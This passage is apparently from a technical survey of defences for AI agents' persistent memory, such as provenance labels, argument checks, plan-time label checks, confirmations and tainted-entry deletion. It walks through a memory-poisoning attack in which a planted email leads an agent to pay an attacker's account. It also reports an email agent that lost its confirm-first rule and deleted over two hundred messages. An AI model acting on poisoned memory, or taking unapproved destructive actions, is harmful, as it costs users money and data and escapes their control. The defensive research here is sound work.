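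Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, finds the memory entries that a call's arguments mention and takes the worst label among them. It then checks each governed argument against a rule that lists the kinds of source that may supply it. A payment's recipient, for example, may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outsider's to-do item. The check ends in one of five verdicts. Four of these are for unacceptable sources, and the builder decides in advance which of the four to use.

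| Verdict | What the program does | Effect on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs the call | The payment goes through only if the account came from a permitted source |
| Deny | Refuses, and tells the agent that untrusted content is involved | The agent can't pay |
| Ask the user | Waits for a decision | The user has to check the account number |
| Strip and retry | Removes the untrusted entries from the prompt and asks the model again | The agent has no account number unless another source supplies one |
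| Repair and retry | Replaces the argument with a value from a permitted source and records both sources | The agent pays the account on a trusted bill, or the program refuses if there is none |

Ouyang and Hou tried three of these responses against six banking attacks from AgentDojo, using an agent based on OpenAI's Codex. In a second test, they made the agent more vulnerable by telling it to trust workflow records in tool results.

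| Response | Ordinary agent: attacks that succeeded | Ordinary agent: tasks completed | Vulnerable agent: attacks that succeeded | Vulnerable agent: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Stripping was slow because the model often repeated the same forbidden call, and the program refused an average of 5.17 calls per run with the ordinary agent. Repairing needed far fewer refusals, but the agent could pay the wrong bill without asking anyone, a danger that refusing doesn't have. The tests don't measure that danger because the replacement values came from the benchmark's own answers. The tests also used only six attacks, so the differences between the three responses are weak evidence.

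Part of the gain comes from not treating the whole context as tainted, as in the 13 mixed tasks described earlier, though some of the nine that went ahead needed a repair first. Ouyang and Hou also tested withholding all stored memories in a separate set of scripted cases. This stopped all three kinds of attack, but the agent then failed all four ordinary tasks.

PPMF, from Xu and colleagues, matches the risk of an action to the authority of the memories that support its arguments. It allows a call if

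lowest authority among the supporting memories ≥ authority required for the action.

Xu and colleagues fixed the required levels before their tests:

| Action | Minimum authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only lookup | External | Look up the Acme invoice |
| Navigation | User history | Open a page the user has used before |
| Outside effect | Confirmed by the user | Send an email |
| Purchase or payment | Confirmed by the user | Pay Acme |
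| Change of password or other secret | Confirmed by the user | Reset the bank password |

On Friday, the account number has only external authority, so PPMF blocks the payment. The agent can still tell the user what is in the summary or look for more information about Acme.

In the main tests, PPMF stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate high-risk action. The most realistic test ran on a local web server, where an attack counted only if it changed something, such as by posting a message or deleting a file. Without a defence, all 20 attacks succeeded. A content filter cut attack success to 30 percent but also blocked all five legitimate actions.

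The perfect scores follow largely from how Xu and colleagues defined the cases. Every attack lacked a recorded confirmation and every legitimate action had one, so the rule gives the right answer whenever the program links each call to the right memory. To make this linking harder, they added 20 unrelated memories to each of 726 tasks. No attack succeeded, but PPMF allowed only 79.4 percent of legitimate actions when the agent retrieved ten memories, and 99.0 percent when it retrieved twenty. With ten, the agent often failed to retrieve the memory that recorded the confirmation.

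Xu and colleagues also tested 250 cases of low-risk work and repeat confirmations. PPMF didn't require needless confirmations in the low-risk work, and where support was missing, one confirmation was enough to continue. But the researchers didn't study how many confirmations a user would face over weeks of use, or how carefully the user would read them.

Both systems depend on a correctly written policy. In MemLineage, an argument without a rule gets only the general label check. In PPMF, a tool assigned too low a risk class can act on outside information. Xu and colleagues assigned most risk classes from the tools' declared effects and used hand-written rules only for ambiguous cases.

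An attacker may also be able to cause a harmful action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose an attacker plants a note that Friday's payment to Bolt failed and should be repeated. The account and amount match values the user has already confirmed, so the second payment passes a check on its arguments and the agent pays twice. A confirmation that covers only one payment would prevent this, but Xu and colleagues' experiments used confirmations without this limit. The experiments also leave out harm that builds up through a series of low-risk actions.

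### Planning without seeing stored values

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, never shows the note about Bolt to the model that plans, so the note can't change the plan. Suppose SPA stored the details of Monday's invoice, and on Friday the user says "pay Acme".

1. The program gives the planning model the request, the list of tools and a description of each stored result. The description covers the result's format, its purpose, its meaning and the request that produced it, but not the account number.
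2. The model writes a complete plan in a small planning language. The plan fetches the stored details, passes the amount and account number to the payment tool, and reports to the user.
3. The program checks that the plan is well formed, for example that no step uses a value before an earlier step has produced it.
4. Before running anything, the program works out the label of every value in the plan. The account number is untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted arguments, so the program rejects the plan.
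5. If a plan passes, the program runs it exactly as written. A separate model without tools can extract information from text, but it can't change the plan. The program then saves the new results with their labels and descriptions.

The planning model writes the description of a result before the tool runs, so the email can't influence it. The model also plans only once for each request. If the program rejects the plan, the model gets no feedback and can't revise it. Girrens and Wang designed it this way to keep an attacker from using repeated rejections to steer the model towards a plan that passes. On Friday, however, the user gets only a failure message, because SPA has no way yet to endorse the account number and try again.

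SPA also checks the conditions that lead to an action. For ordered trust levels, its rule is

trust(step) = min { trust(x) : x is an argument of the step or part of a condition that led to it }.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Bolt again only if the stored note records that the last payment failed. The account number is trusted, but whether to pay depends on an untrusted note, so the payment step becomes untrusted and the program rejects it. The argument checks in MemLineage and PPMF can miss this case.

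Girrens and Wang used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to compare SPA with a version that showed stored values to the planning model. They tested both on the AgentDojo sequences described earlier, 97 tasks of two to five requests each.

| Set-up | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Stored result reused when available | Reused, counting missing results as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
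| Stored values visible, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% | 76.1% |
| Descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 80.1% |
| Descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% | 73.4% |

Hiding the stored values lowered the task completion rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the label checks lowered it by another 27.2. About 45 percent of the runs with label checks ended because the program rejected the plan. The effect of hiding values varied widely between domains. In banking, the agent completed 81.3 percent of tasks with values visible and 56.2 percent with them hidden. In travel, it did better with them hidden, but there were only 20 travel tasks.

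The reuse figures of 95.4 and 89.9 percent show that the planning model can usually pick the right result from its description. They cover only cases in which an earlier request had stored that result. The stricter figures in the last column are lower because no suitable result was stored in 17 to 19 percent of cases.

The attack results are much weaker evidence, so the case for SPA rests mainly on its design. Attacks succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases with the label checks off, which left the checks almost nothing to stop. In two of the successes recorded with the checks on, the program had rejected the plan but AgentDojo still counted the attack as successful. Girrens and Wang also say that their attack, which targets the current request, is a poor test of instructions stored in memory for later.

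SPA has an optional mode that also hides the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, in case one of the tools is malicious. The model plans with hypothetical tools based on the request, and the program then looks for real tools that match. This matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and the agent completed only 9.7 percent of tasks with label checks on.

### What each choice leaves open

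| Choice | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Work it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store only the user's words | Tool results and the agent's replies don't enter memory directly | Attacks within one session, and text the user repeats or pastes | Recalling what the agent found or suggested |
| Write nothing after an untrusted read | No entry can come from content the agent has read in a listed untrusted tool | Attacks within one session, and untrusted tools missing from the list | Keeping anything from a session that read mail |
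| Taint the session | No listed outward tool runs after a tainted read | Biased answers, and outward tools missing from the list | Reading mail and then answering it |
| Check the arguments | No untrusted value authorises a governed action, if the records are right | Biased answers, and harmful actions with trusted arguments | Acting on details that only an outsider supplied |
| Hide stored values from the planner | Stored text can't change the plan, and the label checks keep untrusted values out of sensitive calls | Biased answers, if untrusted text may reach the user | Work that needs a new plan after reading something, and acting on outside data |

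A biased answer can do harm without any tool call. Suppose Monday's email also says that Bolt is about to go bankrupt, and the agent saves this in its notes. On Friday the user asks which supplier to use, and the agent recommends Acme. Session taint doesn't block the answer because the agent sends nothing, and the argument checks have no call to inspect. The user may then place the order personally, outside the agent's controls.

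The two defences that keep untrusted content out of memory do prevent this, unless the agent reads the email again. SPA can prevent it too, because it treats the reply to the user as a place where information leaves the plan. The program checks each item's label and puts a marker in place of any item the policy forbids. But a policy strict enough to remove the claim about Bolt would also remove most summaries of the user's mail. Showing the claim and saying that it came from an email would be more useful, but the program can do this only if the entry still has its provenance tag.

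### Why the utility figures can't be ranked

The percentages for PPMF, session taint and SPA measure different things, so PPMF's higher figure doesn't show that it is the best choice. In Xu and colleagues' test, PPMF allowed 100 percent of legitimate actions, which were high-risk actions that the user had already confirmed. Session taint with indexed conversations completed 71 percent of tasks, but Piet and colleagues averaged that figure over seven types of email task, including simple recall that no outward policy would affect. SPA with label checks completed 35.3 percent of whole tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, but Girrens and Wang's small model failed more than a third of those tasks even without label checks.

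Comparing each system with its own undefended version removes some of the difference between models, but the size of each loss still depends on how many of the test's tasks require the agent to read untrusted content and then act. The score for session taint ranges from 72.3 to 90.1 percent depending on which of Piet and colleagues' weights are used, with no change to the policy. A fair ranking would need the same agent, tasks and attacks for all five choices, and a count of the confirmations each requires from the user.

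## Confirming, approving and deleting tainted entries

If the policy engine blocks Friday's payment, the user still owes Acme money, so someone has to confirm the stored account number or supply a trusted one. If the stored number is the attacker's, the user needs to remove it from memory, along with everything the agent derived from it.

### Who may promote an entry

An endorsement raises an entry's trust level, so an attacker who could trigger one wouldn't need to launder anything. The safeguard against this is robust declassification. The term comes from secrecy, where declassifying a document lets more people read it, and the process is robust if an outsider can't cause or steer the release. Applied to trust labels, it requires that untrusted data can't cause its own promotion. Louck takes this condition from 2017 work by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, along with a related one, transparent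 endorsement, which allows only someone already trusted on the matter to raise the data's trust level.

A program that promoted the attacker's account number because the invoice labels it verified would plainly break the condition. The problem is less obvious when a language model decides. In PerMIT, a user, a model or both can decide at the confirmation gate, and Jiang and colleagues saw no successful attacks on Trojan Hippo when models decided. This result is encouraging but not a guarantee, because an attacker can try to persuade a model that reads the attacker's text.

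The program records the same click whether the user compared the account number with a signed contract or approved because the email looked professional. Only the comparison satisfies the condition, because the deciding evidence then comes from the contract.

### What an approval covers

| | Confirming a stored value | Confirming one exact action | Agreement between trusted sources |
|---|---|---|---|
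| Example | The user confirms Acme's account number for the payment tool | The user confirms a payment of $4,000 to that account | The supplier register and the bank both give that number for Acme |
| What it permits | Later uses of the value within the approval's scope | One payment | Actions that rely on the value |
| The user's work | One check | A check every time | None |
| Main danger | The approval outlasts the reason for it | The user stops reading | The sources share an error or an attacker |

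PerMIT's approvals are of the first kind. Each one applies to an exact value and a named tool, whatever the task, purpose, time or other arguments of the call. If a user confirms Acme's account to pay a $400 bill in March, that approval also allows a $40,000 payment to the account in July without another confirmation.

Xu and colleagues' design allows narrower approvals. Each applies to a particular user, target and class of risk, and can have an expiry date or an amount limit. But their experiments didn't test these limits.

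PerMIT also lets users share approvals. Once enough users have confirmed an entry for a tool, later users can skip the check. Each identity counts once per entry, so the scheme's safety depends on how many identities an attacker can obtain.

### TMA-NM's rule and the Acme payment

Louck's system combines agreement between sources with confirmation of an exact action. When the agent requests a payment, the program takes these steps:

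1. It identifies the value that matters most, here the account to pay.
2. It looks for untrusted entries that supplied this value. If there are none, it allows the payment.
3. If at least two independent trusted sources support the value, it raises the trust of those entries and allows the payment.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact payment. If it finds one, it uses it up and allows the payment.
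5. If there is no authorisation, it refuses.

On Friday, the weekly summary supplied the attacker's account number. Neither the supplier register nor the bank links that number to Acme, so the program needs the user's authorisation. If the invoice had been genuine and both sources had confirmed the number, the agent could have paid without asking the user. If only one source had confirmed it, the program would still have needed the user's authorisation.

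The second route, promotion by trusted sources, matters for ordinary work. When Louck removed it, attacks still failed, but task success fell from 96 to 77 percent. He suggests requiring two sources for routine, reversible actions, three or more for large payments, and the user's authorisation for the riskiest actions. He has no data on how often two independent sources would be available in practice.

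The user's authorisation is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time random number and a timestamp. Suppose the user checks the contract and authorises $4,000 to the account ending in 11. The agent then reads another tainted note before it makes the call. If no pair of trusted sources supports either account, these are the possible outcomes:

| The agent's next request | Result |
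|---|---|
| $4,000 to the account ending in 11 | Allowed, and the token is spent |
| $4,000 to the account ending in 77 | Refused, because the payee has changed |
| $9,000 to the account ending in 11 | Refused, because the amount has changed |
| A second payment of $4,000 to the account ending in 11 | Refused if the first has used the token |

The route through trusted sources is less strict. As published, it checks the account but not the amount, so it could approve an inflated payment to Acme's real account, or the same payment twice. It also raises the trust level of whole entries, so if the summary contains a confirmed account number and an attacker's web address, both could gain the same authority. Raising the trust level of only the confirmed value would be safer.

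### Approvals the agent remembers

Memory also carries records of past approvals. Suppose the agent's notes contain the line "The user approved payments to Acme". The line may be false, because an attacker planted it or because the agent misread a request to look up an invoice. It may be broader than the actual approval, because the user approved only a single payment of $400. Or the approval may have expired. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a payment instruction valid until June 30. If the agent saves the instruction without the date, it may send money to an obsolete account in July.

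The line would read the same in all these cases, so the engine can't use it to determine whether Friday's payment has approval. It must look for a matching approval in its own record, which only the user interface can write to. If there is none, it should ask the user. The agent can still use its note to remind the user of an earlier approval.

The engine's record should also include restrictions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an email agent condensed its context and lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

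Cerruti and colleagues built a benchmark, EAL-Bench, to measure such errors when there is no attacker. One model reads an organisation's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. A second model receives requests for purchases, security measures or trades and must judge them from this memory alone. A hidden ledger determines which requests are permitted. In one case, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee, then limits the permission to lunches. A later purchasing record lists the supplier under lunches and refreshments, and the first model wrongly adds refreshments to the permission.

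The results below are averages over the three fields, with seven models writing the memories and two acting on them. The last two rows are for structured records with updates.

| How the model keeps the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated as messages arrive | 14.9% | 90.2% |
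| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated as messages arrive | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Records rebuilt from the full history at every third update | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| Instruction to record only permissions from authorised approvers | 13.5% | 92.2% |

The acting models made no mistakes in a preliminary test with correct memories. When the memory contained a false permission, they acted on it in 99.0 percent of trials. Using a model that is careful when acting therefore helps little if its memory is wrong.

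Rebuilding helps because the writer works from the original messages again, but errors can soon return. In a small procurement test, the agent carried out 2.5 percent of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The instruction about approvers helped in procurement and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised the rate from 10.5 to 20.4 percent.

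Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether a claim stored in memory keeps the limits that its source places on its use. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories from 50 customer-service conversations. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim, such as where they live. In the other, the same claim comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. A later task requires the claim, for example to update the user's profile, but the agent may make the update only if the user stated the claim.

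Seven models wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. In the other, the model kept none of the 350 claims. On average, claims gained authority in 17.8 percent of the histories without authorisation. The models kept the claim in only 26.0 percent of those histories, so about two thirds of the claims they kept gained authority.

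When the researchers also required the models to keep the claim, the error rate rose to 55.8 percent. It fell to 9.9 percent when they told the models to preserve the speaker and any endorsement as well. A similar prompt did not help the small models that Xu and colleagues tested, so newer models seem better at keeping sources. But that rate is too high for a record that authorises payments.

Zhan and colleagues then gave seven models memories with no source or authority label, and the models took the unauthorised action in 50.3 percent of cases on average. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, storing an authority label with each memory cut the rate from 16.9 percent to zero. Success on legitimate tasks barely changed, at 39.7 percent without labels and 40.0 percent with them. To create the labels, a model chose the message that best supported each memory,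 and ordinary code turned the sender's role into a label. The drop to zero therefore depends on the model choosing well enough. An engine that records the source when the content arrives would not need a model to make that choice.

Even an approval in the engine's record can be too broad. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how the code of production agents turns one approval into a stored permission. The agents differ in how much they keep of what the user saw when approving. If the record includes a command's name but not its arguments, for instance, approving one harmless use also approves harmful ones.

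### What the user has to see

All of these designs leave some decisions to the user, and their guarantees depend on the user deciding correctly. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming. Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the authorisation channel. Jiang and colleagues trust whatever passes the gate.

PerMIT's gate shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. For the Acme payment, a good confirmation screen would show:

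- the full account number and the amount;
- the original source, such as "email received on Monday from a first-time sender", and the fact that the number came through two of the agent's own notes;
- the account number in the supplier register, if there is one, with any difference highlighted;
- what the approval permits and when it expires.

Describing the source as "from your weekly summary" would be true but useless. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the provenance tag, because a model that has read the email might repeat the attacker's explanation. The number from the register is especially important because nobody can tell who owns an account by looking at its number.

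Browser warnings are better studied than approvals for agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but about a third of Firefox's. They continued past a quarter or fewer of the malware and phishing warnings in both browsers. So people don't dismiss every warning by habit, and the design of the warning probably matters. But these warnings interrupted users who wanted to visit a website, and users may form stronger habits with an assistant that asks for approval several times a day.

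Neither Xu and colleagues' experiments nor the PerMIT tests on Trojan Hippo show whether a person would notice a wrong account number on the fiftieth confirmation request. Until someone measures this, it seems wise to save confirmations for actions that are hard to reverse and rely on trusted sources for routine ones.

### Deleting an entry and its descendants

Suppose the payment went through on Friday and the agent saved a receipt with the account number. The user then learns the invoice was fake and deletes Monday's note. The account number is still in the weekly summary and the receipt, so the agent can pay the attacker again in a later session.

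Parent links let the program find these copies:

| Entry | Recorded parent |
|---|---|
| Monday's note | The attacker's email |
| Wednesday's summary | Monday's note |
| Friday's receipt | Wednesday's summary |

Effective history follows the links from an entry back to its sources. To delete the descendants, the program follows them the other way. Write C(x) for the entries that list x as a parent. The descendants of x are then

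Desc(x) = C(x) ∪ ⋃ Desc(c), with c ranging over C(x).

A search from the email finds the note, the summary and the receipt. The search should start there because the agent may have written a second note from the email, which a search from the first note would miss.

The program has to keep the links between entries even after it deletes their text. If the agent had already deleted the weekly summary together with its tag, the receipt would point to a missing entry, and the program couldn't follow the links any further. In Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, the log still proves that a deleted entry existed, but the program can't recover the entry's parents from the hash in the log, so it has to keep the list of parents separately. TMA-NM's entries have no such list, so a user couldn't use them to find everything derived from one email.

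In Liu's memory design, an item is available only while none of its direct or indirect sources is revoked or quarantined, so the program doesn't need a separate search for descendants. If the user revokes Monday's note, the summary and the receipt become unavailable from the next model call, though a call already under way keeps what it has loaded. The summary's line about Bolt also becomes unavailable, so the program should write a new summary from the remaining clean notes.

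### How well agents repair their memory

Removing a false entry without losing useful ones is hard even before the agent has based further summaries on it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 310 cases across 24 configurations, combining two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. An attacker's content persisted in memory in 84.2 percent of cases on average. The researchers then asked the agent to repair its memory without identifying the false content. The repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the false content and kept every required harmless memory.

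The agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3 percent of the poisoned cases but kept all the required memories in only 62.5 percent. They did both in 56.1 percent, so in about 30 percent of cases they dealt with the false content but lost something the user needed. A test that checked only the false content would have counted those repairs as successes.

The results also varied widely between configurations. These are the rates of successful repair with A-MEM:

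| Model | OpenClaw with A-MEM | Hermes with A-MEM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.6% | 21.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 89.4% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 24.0% |

Both columns use the same memory system and models, so the agent software makes a large difference. Each configuration ran each case only once, and a judge model evaluated the repairs, so small differences between configurations mean little. The judge agreed with two human reviewers on about 91 percent of the 500 verdicts checked across the benchmark.

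The repair started from a copy of the memory made just after the attack, before any later sessions, so the agent didn't have to find a monthly summary derived from a weekly one. But a user who knows which email was fake could give a more specific request than the benchmark did. With parent links, the program could also list the affected entries, leaving the agent only to rewrite the summaries.

### Does deletion clear past actions?

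Deleting a note stops later sessions from reading it, but doesn't change what earlier sessions read. If the user deletes Monday's note, the weekly summary still contains information from the attacker's email and should stay untrusted. If the engine recalculated the summary's label from its remaining parents, it might find none and mark the summary trusted. An attacker could then get an untrusted entry marked trusted by persuading the agent to delete the notes it came from.

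A session that loaded the note before the deletion should also stay tainted until it ends, because the note is still in its context. To replace the summary with a clean one, the agent must write it in a new session that reads no tainted entries.

Deletion doesn't undo effects outside memory either. The attacker still has the money, and the account number may still be in the company's accounting system. An approval can also remain after the entry it was based on is deleted, so the user has to revoke it as well. PerMIT, for example, makes a separate trusted copy when the user confirms a value. Deleting the untrusted original would presumably leave that copy in place, where the payment tool could still use it.

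To find the other effects, the program can identify every session that read the email or anything derived from it, then list the payments, messages and file changes that followed in those sessions. In the example, the list includes Friday's payment to Acme but not the Bolt payment, which the agent made in a separate session based on an entry the user had typed. Some of the listed actions will be harmless, so someone has to check each one. Both the list and the checks require the program to keep its record of reads and tool calls after the poisoned text is deleted.
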